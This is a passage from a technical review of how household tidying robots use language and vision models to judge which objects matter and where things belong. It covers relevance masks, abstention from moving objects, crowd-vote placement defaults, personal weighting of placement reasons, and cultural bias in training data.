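π(f(s_A, l)) = π(f(s_B, l)).

The resident wants a detour in room A and the direct route in room B. No policy of this kind can do both, however large or well trained it is. A policy that acts at random would have the same chance of taking the detour in both rooms. Such policies cannot follow any preference that requires different behaviour depending on the deleted object.

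Demonstrations don't help either. LGA trains its policy to minimise the squared difference between its movements and the demonstrated ones. Suppose the resident demonstrates the task equally often in each room, swinging 40 cm to the left in room A and going straight in room B. With the orchid deleted, these look like two different responses to the same scene. The policy that minimises the error swings 20 cm to the left every time, which may be too close to the orchid in room A and is pointless in room B. More demonstrations in the same proportion would leave the answer at 20 cm. (The follow-up to LGA treats such a pair of demonstrations as a sign that the user has an unstated preference.)

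A robot could take the longer route through every room. This would add some time, and it would protect the orchid only until the resident moved it onto that route.

Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, state the conditions under which ignoring part of a scene is harmless. They divide the state into a relevant part s⁺ and an irrelevant part s⁻, and follow earlier work in assuming two things:

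- The reward, a score for how good the outcome is, depends only on s⁺ and the robot's action.
- How s⁺ changes depends only on s⁺ and the robot's action.

A heavy pot in the arm's path breaks the second condition, because hitting it changes where the cloth goes. The orchid beside the route may meet the second condition but break the first, because how well the resident thinks the robot has done depends on where the orchid is. Whether an object belongs in s⁻ therefore depends partly on the person. A model can learn from the internet that orchids don't affect laundry, but not whether this resident minds drips.

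This argument applies only when the policy has no other access to the scene. Peng and colleagues also tested a version of LGA that receives the original image alongside the reduced one. It also performed better than ordinary imitation when colours changed or a new distractor appeared, so at least in that experiment, the robot didn't need to lose the original image to gain robustness. Kim and colleagues also give the robot the whole camera image. They use masks only during training, as a target for what the robot's internal model should reconstruct.

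The resident can also change the instruction, l. If they say "put the wet cloth in the basket, and keep it away from the orchid", an LLM would very likely keep the orchid in the abstraction. If the model deletes the orchid anyway, it overrides the resident, and later components can do little about it. LGA's policy would receive neither the orchid nor the sentence. A VLA behind BYOVLA would receive the sentence, but with an image that doesn't contain the orchid. Song and colleagues define their protected set as a target, an anchor and the robot, so it would not include a third object that the resident mentions. The orchid would be kept only if plants were not on the list of distractors.

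All this can go unnoticed, since the cloth ends up in the basket either way. But an explicit mask is easier to inspect than what a VLA ignores internally. Before the robot moves, a tester can run the reversal test on the mask by giving the instruction with and without the sentence about the orchid and checking whether the orchid appears. A resident could make a similar check if the robot showed them the list. Peng and colleagues recommend letting a person edit the abstraction when the stakes are high or preferences are personal.

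### Discouraging attention instead of deleting

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) compares deletion with a gentler use of the same relevance judgements. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot watches demonstrations and infers a reward function, a rule that scores how well a movement serves the person. A few demonstrations usually fit many such rules. If someone carries a mug in a wide curve, they may be avoiding a laptop, staying close to another person, or following a path they prefer for its shape.

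In one task, a robot arm hands over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. A list of 19 numbers describes each moment: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and returns a mask m with a one or a zero for each number. For "stay away from the laptop", the correct mask keeps only the positions of the hand and the laptop.

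A *hard* mask multiplies every number marked irrelevant by zero before the reward function receives it. Masked IRL uses a *soft* mask, which leaves the numbers in place and adds a penalty during training. For each number j marked irrelevant, the system adds random noise to that number alone and checks how much the predicted reward changes:

L_mask = E Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | l) − r(s | l)|.

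Here r(s | l) is the predicted reward for state s under instruction l, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with noise in number j, and E is the average over the training examples. The factor (1 − m_j) removes the penalty for numbers marked relevant. Training minimises

J = L_IRL + λ · L_mask,

where L_IRL is small when the reward function explains the demonstrations well and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

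A simplified case shows why the soft mask tolerates mistakes. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the 19 numbers, and GPT-4o wrongly marks one of the laptop's coordinates as irrelevant. Under a hard mask, that coordinate is always zero, so its weight has no effect and no demonstration can change this. Under a soft mask, noise between 0 and 1 changes the reward by half the size of the weight on average, so using the coordinate costs λ|w|/2 per state. If the demonstrations clearly depend on where the laptop is, a nonzero weight improves L_IRL by more than this, and training keeps it. If the link is only a coincidence in a few demonstrations, the penalty usually wins. The mask works as a default that enough evidence from the user can overcome. (The actual system uses a neural network, but the trade-off is the same.)

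Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated people who could want the mug near to or far from the table, the laptop, the person or the person's face, and could care about its tilt, which gives 242 possible preferences. They trained on 40 of these and fine-tuned on 30 others, then checked how often the learned reward picked the better of two movements. With perfect masks, both kinds of masking beat a method that only received the instruction as an extra input. With GPT-4o's masks, soft masking kept its advantage, but hard masking did poorly, especially with more demonstrations. The researchers attribute this to hard masks removing information that mattered.

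Soft masking also needed fewer demonstrations. It did well with as few as five per preference, and the method without masks needed 4.7 times as many on average to match it. Few residents would want to show a robot the same chore 20 times, so this saving is a strong practical argument for using a model's relevance judgements in some form.

The quality of the masks depended heavily on the wording of the request. The researchers also gave deliberately vague instructions, such as "stay away" without an object, or just "table". A second LLM, GPT-5, compared the demonstration with the shortest path and proposed a clearer instruction, which was right 76.4% of the time.

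| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| After clarification | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |

*Precision* is the share of numbers marked relevant that were relevant. GPT-4o's precision was 0.53, so nearly half of the numbers it kept were irrelevant, which mainly slows learning. *Recall* is the share of relevant numbers that GPT-4o kept. It matters more for someone with an orchid, because the mask deletes any relevant number that GPT-4o misses. With ambiguous instructions, the masks lost 9% of the relevant numbers. Clarification improved precision a good deal but not recall. The perfect recall for clear instructions is encouraging, though it comes from six simple preferences about distance to the table, the laptop or the person. Richer preferences are probably harder, given how badly hard masks did on them.

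The advantage of soft masks also held on a real robot arm. Two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. With GPT-4o's masks, Hwang and colleagues' method chose movements that fell short of the best available ones by 44.8% less than the method without masks did.

Soft masking still needs evidence. If the resident never demonstrates a detour round the orchid, nothing counteracts the penalty and the robot learns to ignore the plant. The orchid also has to be in the description. The 19 numbers cover only a hand, a person, a laptop and a table, so the robot could not learn a preference about anything else, whichever numbers GPT-4o marked.

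Relevance scores can also help a robot infer what the person controlling it wants. GUIDER infers which object a remote operator wants to grasp, partly from how they steer the robot's arm, so that the robot can help. *Utilizing Vision-Language Models as Action Models for Intent Recognition and Assistance* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a VLM that scores how well each object matches the operator's request, such as "please hand me the television remote". An LLM also ranks the object names. The system combines these scores with the evidence from the operator's movements and starts to help once its confidence in one object passes a threshold.

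Suppose the operator has asked for the remote but is now steering towards a pair of glasses. The VLM assigns a probability of 0.95 to the remote and 0.05 to the glasses, while the movements so far favour the glasses nine to one. If the system multiplies the two, the glasses get a probability of 0.32. Once the movements favour them 99 to one, this rises to 0.84. The operator can overcome the model's default by continuing to steer towards the glasses, or change the request at any time.

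This works only while the glasses remain a candidate. To save computation, Contreras and colleagues also prune objects with very low combined scores, and once the glasses were pruned, steering towards them would no longer count. They describe a planned study and report no results. Later, *GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) tested the system without the VLM by replaying recordings of one operator on a real arm. In all 20 grasping steps, the right object was among the candidates, and the system settled on it after 3.7 seconds on average, well before the operator tried to grasp it. So for simple tabletop tasks, the operator's movements may reveal the target early enough without a VLM to rate which objects are relevant.

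## Objects the user wants left alone

A relevance mask can make a robot ignore something the resident cares about, but a tidying robot can also make the opposite mistake and treat an object as clutter when the resident wants it left where it is. If a robot boxes up the half-finished jigsaw in the invented living room, it undoes several evenings' work. Many tidying systems could not leave the jigsaw alone even if they understood jigsaws perfectly, because they can only choose where to move things.

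### When every object has to go somewhere

*TidyBot* (2023) defines household cleanup as picking up each object on the floor and putting it away. If the user wants a jigsaw left on the floor, the robot can still only choose which surface or container to move it to. The floor isn't an option, so even a model that chose better locations would move the jigsaw.

A benchmark can also assume that every object should be put somewhere, even when the people who supplied its data left some objects out of their arrangements. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 online workers arrange household objects in places such as a pantry or a fridge. Each set included some random items, and the workers were told to arrange only what they considered relevant. The researchers then built the PARSEC benchmark by removing objects from the finished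 arrangements and having models put them back. Every object in the test therefore has a right place, so the test doesn't penalize a model that never leaves anything out.

*RobotAgentBench* mildly penalizes unnecessary interference. In one test, the robot has to find and touch the objects that need attention, and it may touch two more objects than there are targets. A wrong touch scores nothing and uses up one of the allowed touches, so the robot can make two mistakes and still touch every target.

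People never list everything a robot should leave alone when they give it a goal. Shah and colleagues suggest that people forget such prohibitions because their homes already satisfy them. For example, a user whose jigsaw is intact is unlikely to think of telling the robot not to take it apart.

One remedy is to penalise the robot for every change it makes. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, this protected a vase but also stopped the robot from putting a fresh battery in a toy train that the person wanted to keep running. The conflict is worse for tidying, which requires moving things. Shah and colleagues' own method assumes that the room is already how people want it, and they note that a robot that assumes this will often do nothing. But a resident who asks for tidying wants part of the room changed and hasn't said which part.

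### An option to leave things out

Collin and Ayub add the missing answer. For each loose object, their robot chooses from

S⁺ = S ∪ {UNPLACED},

so it can either name a surface or abstain. Abstention here is a judgement about the user, who would not put this object on any of the furniture. It differs from holding back because the robot is unsure. (Collin's own description of the project, *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement* (2026), mentions ambiguous scenes as another reason to abstain, but the published method has no separate rule for them.)

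UNPLACED still covers different wishes. A jigsaw that must stay on the carpet and a toothbrush found in the kitchen would both count as unplaced, although the resident presumably wants the toothbrush taken to the bathroom. The robot also makes no decision about objects already on a surface, so the test doesn't cover a jigsaw on the coffee table.

Collin and Ayub built APOR, a benchmark of simulated rooms, to test abstention. It covers ten organising styles, such as "Cluttercore", whose users display as much as possible, and "Exclusionist", whose users put out very little. The 30 synthetic users, three per style, each have five rooms with six arrangements per room, or 900 arrangements in all. The LLM Gemma played the users and decided where they would put things. In each test, a method receives five arrangements of a room as examples and has to complete the sixth after some or all of its objects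 have been removed from the furniture.

Collin and Ayub compared three methods. In the first, Ramachandruni and Chernova's ContextSortLM, an LLM writes rules from each example arrangement, merges them into one description that allows several right places for an object, and completes a list of pick-and-place commands. Collin and Ayub added UNPLACED as an option.

The second is a small model trained from scratch for each user and room. It learns a list of 32 numbers, a vector, for every object and every surface, with UNPLACED treated as one more surface. It then scores each pairing of an object x with a surface s:

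score(x, s) = E(x) · v(s) + b(s).

E(x) is the object's vector, and v(s) combines the surface's own vector with information about what is already on it and in the rest of the room. b(s) is a learned bias towards or away from the surface. The model converts the scores into probabilities. It has learned nothing from the internet or from other users, so it has no default about where jigsaws usually go. It probably has little information about where to put an object that appears in none of the examples.

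The third method, APOLLO, is a hybrid. The small model decides unless its two most probable answers are nearly tied. The *margin* is

m(x) = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of those two answers. If the margin is below a threshold, 0.05 on APOR, the LLM method decides instead. Suppose the small model gives a probability of 0.40 to leaving the jigsaw out and 0.30 to the toy shelf. The margin is 0.10, and the robot leaves the jigsaw alone. At 0.36 and 0.33 the margin is only 0.03, and the decision passes to the LLM.

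| Method | Where to place | When not to place | All loose objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM method | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Per-user model | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Hybrid | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The "where to place" score covers only objects that the simulated user did put somewhere, and gives the share for which the method chose the same surface. "When not to place" covers only objects that the user left out, and gives the share that the method also left out. (Collin and Ayub average within scenes and then across styles, so the last column is not a simple mixture of the other two.)

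The LLM method was best at choosing surfaces, but it put away nearly four in five of the objects the user would have left out. The small model, which has no general knowledge of homes, put away fewer than half of them. Nobody in APOR tells the robot to leave anything alone, so in these errors the methods guessed wrong from examples rather than ignoring an instruction.

However, a robot that never put anything away would score 1.00 on when not to place and zero on where to place. Based on the share of unplaced objects in each style, its score on all objects would be about 0.30, which is better than the LLM method's and not far below the other two. The small model's placement score of 0.17 may be low partly because it left out objects it should have put away, since the score doesn't distinguish that mistake from choosing the wrong shelf.

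The hybrid's advantage over the small model is only 0.01 overall. Collin and Ayub chose the threshold by trying different values on saved predictions, so some of that lead may come from tuning. The hybrid mostly trades abstention for placement, because it hands 57% of the objects to the LLM. A narrower rule might work better, with the robot consulting the LLM when two shelves are nearly tied but leaving the object alone when UNPLACED is one of the two leading answers. APOR counts all mistakes equally, but a resident can more easily put away a jigsaw the robot left out than rebuild one it took apart.

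These figures are weak evidence of how often robots would make this mistake in real homes. Gemma invented the preferences, and the automatic checks ensured only that the arrangements were valid, not that any real person would want them. The abstention rates also depend partly on a design choice, because the researchers kept a random 40% of the objects that Gemma's users had left unplaced and dropped the rest. If the test had included more of them, the LLM method would probably have fallen further behind overall. It was the only LLM method they ran on APOR, and it used Llama 3.3, a text-only model from 2024. A newer model might well abstain more reliably. No method got even 40% of the objects right, and Collin and Ayub call the results a proof of concept.

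### Why the LLM seldom abstained

LLMs also have trouble rejecting every option in tasks unrelated to tidying. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from multiple-choice maths questions and told nine models to abstain if no listed option was valid. The models still chose a wrong option between 10% and 52% of the time, with GPT-5 at 12% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 21%. They did this even on questions they had answered correctly in every run when the right answer was listed, so ignorance doesn't explain all of the errors.

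On questions it could reliably answer, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option 31% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty for wrong answers, and 9% when the prompt also included an instruction to abstain if no option was valid. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect. So a designer who adds UNPLACED to a list of surfaces should probably also explain in the prompt when to use it.

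VLMs have a similar weakness. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that they struggled to choose "none of the above" when it was the right answer, though two models did so almost perfectly when the other options came from unrelated subjects. Adding this option to questions that already had a valid answer also lowered one model's accuracy on a set of images from 61.4% to 55.7%.

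Exam questions are only an analogy for tidying, but tidying a living room is more like a hard question than an easy one. A shelf is rarely an absurd place for a jigsaw, even one the user wants left alone.

This may also help explain the results in more complex rooms. Collin and Ayub scored the rooms by the complexity of their furniture and divided them into thirds. From the simplest third to the most complex, the LLM method's abstention score fell from 0.25 to 0.16, while its placement score fell only from 0.32 to 0.27. The small model's abstention score fell from 0.62 to 0.57.

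They did not test the cause. A likely cause is that complex furniture has more surfaces, and every plausible surface competes with UNPLACED. Suppose an LLM gives "leave it out" three times the weight of any single plausible surface. With nine such surfaces, it leaves the jigsaw out 3 times in 12, or 25%. With 16, it does so 3 times in 19, or 16%, although the relative weights haven't changed. The small model can learn from the examples how often this user leaves things out of this room, which would keep its rate steadier. An experiment that added shelves while keeping the user and the objects the same could test this explanation.

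The hybrid's abstention score held up at 0.52 in the middle third of rooms by complexity, then dropped to 0.38 in the most complex rooms. Presumably the hybrid was passing uncertain cases to the LLM, which was least likely to abstain in those rooms.

### Looking again before tidying

Sometimes a robot treats an object as clutter because it hasn't seen the object properly. Kwon, Hu and colleagues, in *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, start from a robot that has to tidy a desk with an elaborate Lego sports car on it. Most people would leave the car on display. But a bag may hide half of it from the camera, and the word "car" in a list of objects doesn't distinguish it from something a toddler put together. Their robot therefore gathers more information before it acts:

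1. An LLM receives the list of objects and writes a yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether the car is made of Lego.
2. The LLM chooses the most useful angle for a close-up: front, back, left, right or top.
3. A robot arm takes the photograph, and a VLM answers the question from it.
4. After up to five rounds of this, the LLM chooses from a list of actions, which can include leaving the object as it is.

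To test the method at scale, the researchers collected photographs of 308 objects on 70 real surfaces, mostly office desks, and had five annotators vote on the best action for each object. The full method did 28 percentage points better on average than an LLM that had only the object names. Most of the gain seems to come from asking questions at all, since a version that answered its questions from the original wide photograph was 6 points behind the full method, a difference that was not statistically significant.

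In a test with a real robot arm and 11 objects, the method chose the right action for 8 objects when a VLM answered the questions and for 10 when a person did. The VLM was InstructBLIP, from 2023, so the result with a person may better indicate what current models could do.

By looking closely, a robot can find out what an object is and what state it is in, such as whether a toy car is made of Lego or a banana is half eaten. An ordinary default may then be enough to protect the object, since people usually leave a finished Lego model alone.

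A photograph can't establish what the owner wants. The researchers' prompt tells the LLM to ask only questions that a photograph can answer, and not to ask whether an object is in use. With a toy train set, the LLM reasoned that the robot should store it unless someone was playing with it, and then asked whether the pieces were connected and laid out. That is a sensible substitute, and it would probably keep the robot from putting away a half-finished jigsaw too. But one resident may be working on the jigsaw every evening, while another gave up on it a month ago and would be glad to have it put away, and close-ups from all five angles could be identical in the two homes. A robot that kept yesterday's photograph could at least check whether anyone had added a piece.

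In Kwon and colleagues' study, a person who could see every photograph still often disagreed with the majority vote, and the annotators agreed with one another only 67% of the time. For example, some wanted a slightly dusty keyboard cleaned, while others would have left it. The annotators were also judging other people's desks, so the "right" answer was what most strangers would do.

In a small follow-up, the researchers took cases in which the person and the system had chosen the same wrong answer. A participant compared that answer with the annotators' choice and suggested what preference might explain the difference, such as not minding a long candle wick. With these preferences in its prompt, the LLM chose the annotators' answer in six of seven cases. Because the participant saw the answers before suggesting the preferences, this is weak evidence that a robot could discover such preferences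 itself. It does suggest that the LLM would usually act on a preference if told about it.

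## Where things are assumed to belong

Once a robot decides to move an object, it needs a *receptacle*, a place such as a drawer or shelf that can hold it. The robot's *placement default* is the receptacle it considers most likely when it takes nothing about this resident into account. Kant and colleagues split that judgement into two steps for Housekeep:

P(receptacle, room | object) = P(room | object) × P(receptacle | object, room).

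For a mug, the most likely room may be the kitchen, and the most likely receptacle there may be a cupboard. These probabilities don't depend on who lives in the home. Designers estimate them from many people's votes, the layouts of example rooms, or the text a language model was trained on.

### Votes and show homes

Kant and colleagues used majority votes to decide where objects belong in Housekeep. They recruited 372 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and showed them one object and one room at a time. The workers sorted the room's receptacles into those where the object would be before tidying, those where it would be afterwards, and those where it was implausible. Ten workers judged each object-room pair, and a receptacle counted as correct if more than half of them chose it for the tidy house. If six of the ten choose the cupboard for a mug and four choose the desk, a robot gets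 full credit for the cupboard and none for the desk.

The workers' instructions noted that preferences vary, and the workers did disagree in their votes. Kant and colleagues also scored each placement by the share of workers who agreed with it. A simulated robot that knew all the votes and put every object in a correct place scored only about 0.65. So even if a robot tidied perfectly by the majority's standard, about one worker in three would consider the average object's place wrong for a tidy house.

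Workers' agreement was "fair to moderate" on a standard scale for about 90% of the data, but only after the researchers dropped the two most discordant votes of every ten. Agreement was higher for tools, stationery and sports equipment than for fruit, medicine and packaged food. The benchmark also leaves out any object with no correct receptacle in the house, which excludes objects that workers disagreed about for every receptacle. Workers had to assume that every object was clean or fresh, so their votes don't cover a mug that someone is still drinking from.

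In 2022, Kant and colleagues had RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, fill in the blank in sentences like "in the kitchen, usually you put the mug in …". Trained on text alone, it ranked receptacles no better than random. Once trained on some of the workers' votes, the system scored 0.81 out of 1 on kinds of object not in that training, compared with 0.46 for random ranking. Its default therefore came mostly from the workers, while the language model helped extend it to new objects. GPT-5.5's guesses about storage in Xu and colleagues' test showed that newer models need less help.

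*TIDEE* (Sarch, Fang and colleagues, 2022) treats an object's right place as wherever the designers of AI2-THOR, a household simulator, had put it. The researchers scattered objects at random in the simulator's houses and trained a simulated robot to detect which ones were out of place and predict what kind of receptacle each belonged on.

Human raters then compared pairs of placements for the same object and chose the more plausible one. They preferred TIDEE's placement to the messy one 92% of the time, but to the designers' original only 34% of the time. They preferred it to the most common receptacle for that kind of object 54% of the time, so a network that used the object's appearance and the rest of the room did only slightly better than a lookup table. The raters were judging what looked plausible in a room where nobody lived, not what they would want in their own homes.

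Sarch and colleagues also showed that a typed sentence can change such a default. Alarm clocks often stand on desks in AI2-THOR, and the system gave three of these clocks a probability of about 0.1 of being out of place. After brief extra training on a sentence that said the desk was the wrong place, the probabilities rose to between 0.62 and 0.76. The training changed only the part of the system that detects misplaced objects. A separate network picks the new place, so a resident who wanted the clock off the desk might still find it somewhere else they didn't want it.

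### Four reasons for putting something somewhere

Votes and layouts record where things go but not why. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, distinguish four reasons:

- *Spatial practicality*: the object fits naturally into the layout of the room.
- *Habitual convenience*: things the person uses often are easy to reach.
- *Semantic coherence*: things that people use together, or for the same purpose, are near each other.
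- *Commonsense appropriateness*: the object is where most people would expect to find it.

In one study, 63 adults arranged objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, once from scratch and once from an existing layout. After each task, they rated their satisfaction and how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". Participants never saw the names of the four reasons for placing objects, but their answers still fell into four groups that broadly matched those reasons and accounted for 61% of the variation. The reasons do overlap. For example, a mug beside the kettle is both convenient and well placed in the room.

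The participants' layouts differed a great deal. Two participants, for example, disagreed about six of the ten objects. One kept apples, bananas and potatoes in the fridge, while the other put the fruit in a bowl and the potatoes in a cabinet. They agreed on the other four, putting the cutlery in drawers, the kettle on the countertop, the spice jar in an upper cupboard and the surface cleaner in a lower cabinet.

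To compare two people's layouts, Fashae and colleagues divided the number of placements they shared by the number of distinct placements across both layouts. For these two kitchens, that is 4 / (10 + 10 − 4) = 0.25. Across all pairs of participants, the average was 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room, so a typical pair agreed on about five objects in ten in the kitchen and fewer than four in the living room.

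Some of these differences may reflect indifference rather than preference. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that real people arranging a fridge were less consistent from one occasion to the next than simulated users who followed fixed rules. When the shelves were identical, people often cared more about which items were together than which shelf they were on. Such a person may not mind a default that picks the "wrong" shelf.

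Fashae and colleagues also tested which reasons went with satisfaction:

| Reason | Change in odds of higher satisfaction | Share of explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial practicality | × 3.01 | 57% |
| Habitual convenience | × 1.90 | 31% |
| Semantic coherence | × 3.10 | 27% |
| Commonsense appropriateness | × 1.62 (not significant) | 7% |

The middle column compares people whose ratings for a reason differed by one standard deviation. The last column comes from 118 free-text explanations of satisfaction ratings. Many explanations gave several reasons.

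Fashae and colleagues suggest that common sense works as a filter, ruling out unsafe or odd places so that people choose among the rest for the other reasons. If nearly everyone avoids the absurd options, common sense can't explain much of the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied people, so its weak result doesn't mean that people would be happy with absurd placements. A designer who accepts this would use a model's default to exclude bad places, but would need something else to choose among the good ones.

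### One mug, two residents

Fashae and colleagues turned the four reasons into a score for a complete arrangement X:

R(X; w) = Σ wₘ · fₘ(X), for m = 1 to 4.

Each f is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the arrangement satisfies one reason. The spatial term falls as objects move away from preferred positions, which the researchers inferred from earlier placements. The habitual term is high when the most-used objects are in the most accessible places, and the semantic term is high when related objects are close together. The common-sense term is based on GPT-4's judgments of how appropriate each placement is. The weights w come from the person's questionnaire answers and add up to 1.

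The example below applies the score to a mug that could go on the desk or in the kitchen cupboard. The scenario and f values are invented, but the weights are those of two participants in the study.

| Reason | f, desk | f, cupboard | Weight, resident A | Weight, resident B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Habitual | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Semantic | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
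| Commonsense | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

For resident A, the desk scores

0.34 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 0.2 ≈ 0.65,

and the cupboard scores 0.58. For resident B, the desk scores 0.51 and the cupboard 0.69. The mug, the rooms and the f values are the same for both, yet the best place is the desk for A and the cupboard for B.

A system that uses only the commonsense term has the weights (0, 0, 0, 1), so its score is R = f₄. That is 0.2 for the desk and 0.9 for the cupboard, whoever lives there. The result is right for B but wrong for A. Learning that A reaches for the mug ten times a day wouldn't change the score, because the habitual term has a weight of zero.

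In practice, a language model's common sense probably includes some of the other reasons, since people write about keeping mugs near kettles for convenience. But this reflects what is convenient for an average household. Without information about A, the model can't give A's routine more weight than B's.

The planner that used this score put 90% and 80% of objects where the two kitchen participants had put them, and 60% and 40% where the two living-room participants had. The 40% was for someone who weighted all four reasons equally, which gave the planner little information about that person's preferences. This is weak evidence that the weights helped, because the researchers reported results for only four people and didn't try one person's weights on another person's room. The planner also made some strange choices, such as putting a throw pillow in a decorative bowl in both living rooms.

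The weights account for only some of the differences between people. The habitual term reflected general patterns of use, so the planner put one participant's potatoes on a metal rack, although that participant kept them in the fridge. Other participants mentioned things that none of the four terms measures directly, such as how a room looks or having a toddler in the house.

### Setting a table for someone else

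Table setting has stronger conventions than most household tasks, so a default might do well there. Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DegustaBot* with 199 people in the United States, who each set five tables on a screen, choosing from 125 pictures of plates, cups, forks, knives and spoons. GPT-4o then received up to four of a person's tables and had to set another as that person would.

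Newman and colleagues measured success by object accuracy and geometric deviation. Object accuracy is how often the model picked exactly the item the person had picked. Geometric deviation is the typical distance between matching items in the two settings, after shifting and rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible.

To find out how much deviation people tolerate, the researchers showed participants randomly disturbed copies of their own tables. They counted a copy as accepted if the participant rated it nearly as highly as the original.

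| Deviation | People likely to accept | Model's tables within this deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.05 | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| 0.10 | 19.9% | 53.2% |

Newman and colleagues conclude that about half of the model's tables would probably be acceptable to at least 20% of people. Four people in five would probably object to a table that only just met that standard, so the result doesn't mean that a particular resident has a one-in-two chance of being pleased. The acceptance figures also cover only the positions of objects, so a table with the wrong forks in the right places would pass.

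Without any of the person's earlier tables, the model relied on its default alone. It picked the right item 3.7% of the time, about as often as a random pick from the 25 items of the right kind (4%). The average deviation was 0.174, well outside the loosest threshold in the table. With two earlier tables, accuracy rose to 9.0% and the average deviation fell to 0.116. Four tables brought little further improvement.

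GPT-4o was poor at exact positions. Current models would probably come closer to a conventional table setting, but they couldn't infer from etiquette that someone likes the blue plate.

### Whose homes the default reflects

When a model learns from the internet where household objects belong, its assumptions reflect the homes pictured there. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of captioned images commonly used for training. They used place names in the captions to identify the country for images of 20 common subjects, including houses. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supplied 48.0% of the images, Africa 3.8% and South America 1.8%. Countries with larger economies tended to supply a larger share (correlation 0.82).

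Those captions were in English. In one collection's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, so part of the imbalance depends on which languages developers include. A picture of a house also doesn't show where its owners keep their mugs. The counts show which surroundings dominate the training data. They give reason to suspect that models' default assumptions about where objects belong are skewed, but they don't measure those assumptions.

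Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured differences in recognition more directly in *Culture Affordance Atlas*. They tested CLIP, an early VLM that scores how well a text matches an image, on Dollar Street. This collection has 38,479 photographs of everyday household items from 63 countries and includes each household's income. CLIP's scores were generally higher for photographs from richer homes.

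The labels were part of the problem. Dollar Street files a straw mat under "bed" and a clay pot under "refrigerator". The researchers tried describing what an object is for instead, such as providing a place to sleep. This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes in how many of the right photographs the models found, by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and by 11 points for SigLIP 2, a newer model. But CLIP also found fewer of the right photographs overall. *Culture Affordance Atlas* also lists 100 objects that are rare in the collection, and 34 of them match no category in any of seven widely used datasets. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports an accuracy gap between income levels that is only slightly smaller than its predecessor's.

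There are similar gaps for disabled users. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) averaged results over 25 versions of CLIP, which were 15.0 percentage points less accurate on images from blind and low-vision users than on images from the web. On clear photographs, they recognised 41.8% of disability-related objects and 58.9% of other objects. In cluttered scenes, where household robots mostly work, the figures were 25.8% and 50.9%.

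None of this measures placement, but a robot that places objects by type will place them badly if it misidentifies them. Even correct recognition may not be enough. In the photographs that Nwatu and colleagues studied, one household in Malawi cleans teeth with charcoal and one in Togo cooks with it. A robot would have to know how the household uses charcoal to decide whether to put it near the washbasin or the stove.

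*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) looks at text models, and it covers how people in different societies judge everyday behaviour, not where they keep their belongings. If models also underestimate how much placement varies, they would treat homes in different countries as more alike than they are. The paper also cites evidence that asking a model in the local language does not necessarily overcome its cultural defaults.

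The placement studies provide little information about groups. Newman and colleagues recorded only that their participants were in the United States, and Fashae and colleagues required theirs to be proficient in English. One participant in the second study, however, preferred to keep the spice jars in a drawer because of their own height, which a default based on an average body would not account for.

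### What most people agree on

Defaults often serve people well because homes have a lot in common. Fashae and colleagues cite research on "scene grammar", which finds that people learn where objects usually appear relative to fixed things such as sinks and stoves. An object in an unexpected place makes a scene harder to process. They also argue that safety and hygiene norms, such as keeping cleaning chemicals away from food, vary less between cultures than taste does.

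The overlap between layouts also gives a rough idea of how well a default could do, which is useful for a robot that would otherwise need instructions for every object. In Fashae and colleagues' study, pairs of participants agreed on the place for about half of the kitchen objects and over a third of the living-room ones. The most popular place for an object matches people at least as often as a randomly chosen person's place does, so a robot that always used it should match the average participant at least about as often as two participants matched each other.

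People who differ from the majority may still resemble one another. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015) uses the technique behind film recommendations to predict where a user would put an object. A robot looks at how the user has arranged other objects and finds patterns shared with other users. The prediction is still a guess based on other people's habits, but those people organise things in a similar way. The paper also cites earlier research in which people had strong feelings about robots organising their personal items, and which suggested that a robot should ask where to store them.

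A system that records only the most popular place for each object loses useful information about how much people agree. With Housekeep's votes, for instance, a robot could put away a screwdriver with some confidence but treat its guess about where medicine belongs as weak.

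## Whether a few examples from the user displace the default

A resident can correct a robot's guesses about where things belong by showing it a few placements. Few people would do this for every object they own, so the robot has to generalize from the examples to objects it wasn't shown. TidyBot (2023) was an early example of a robot that did this with an LLM.

### From examples to a rule

Suppose the resident of the invented living room gives four examples. The mug and the notebook go on the desk, and the plate and the wine glass go in the cupboard. With the method that *TidyBot* describes, the robot would proceed as follows:

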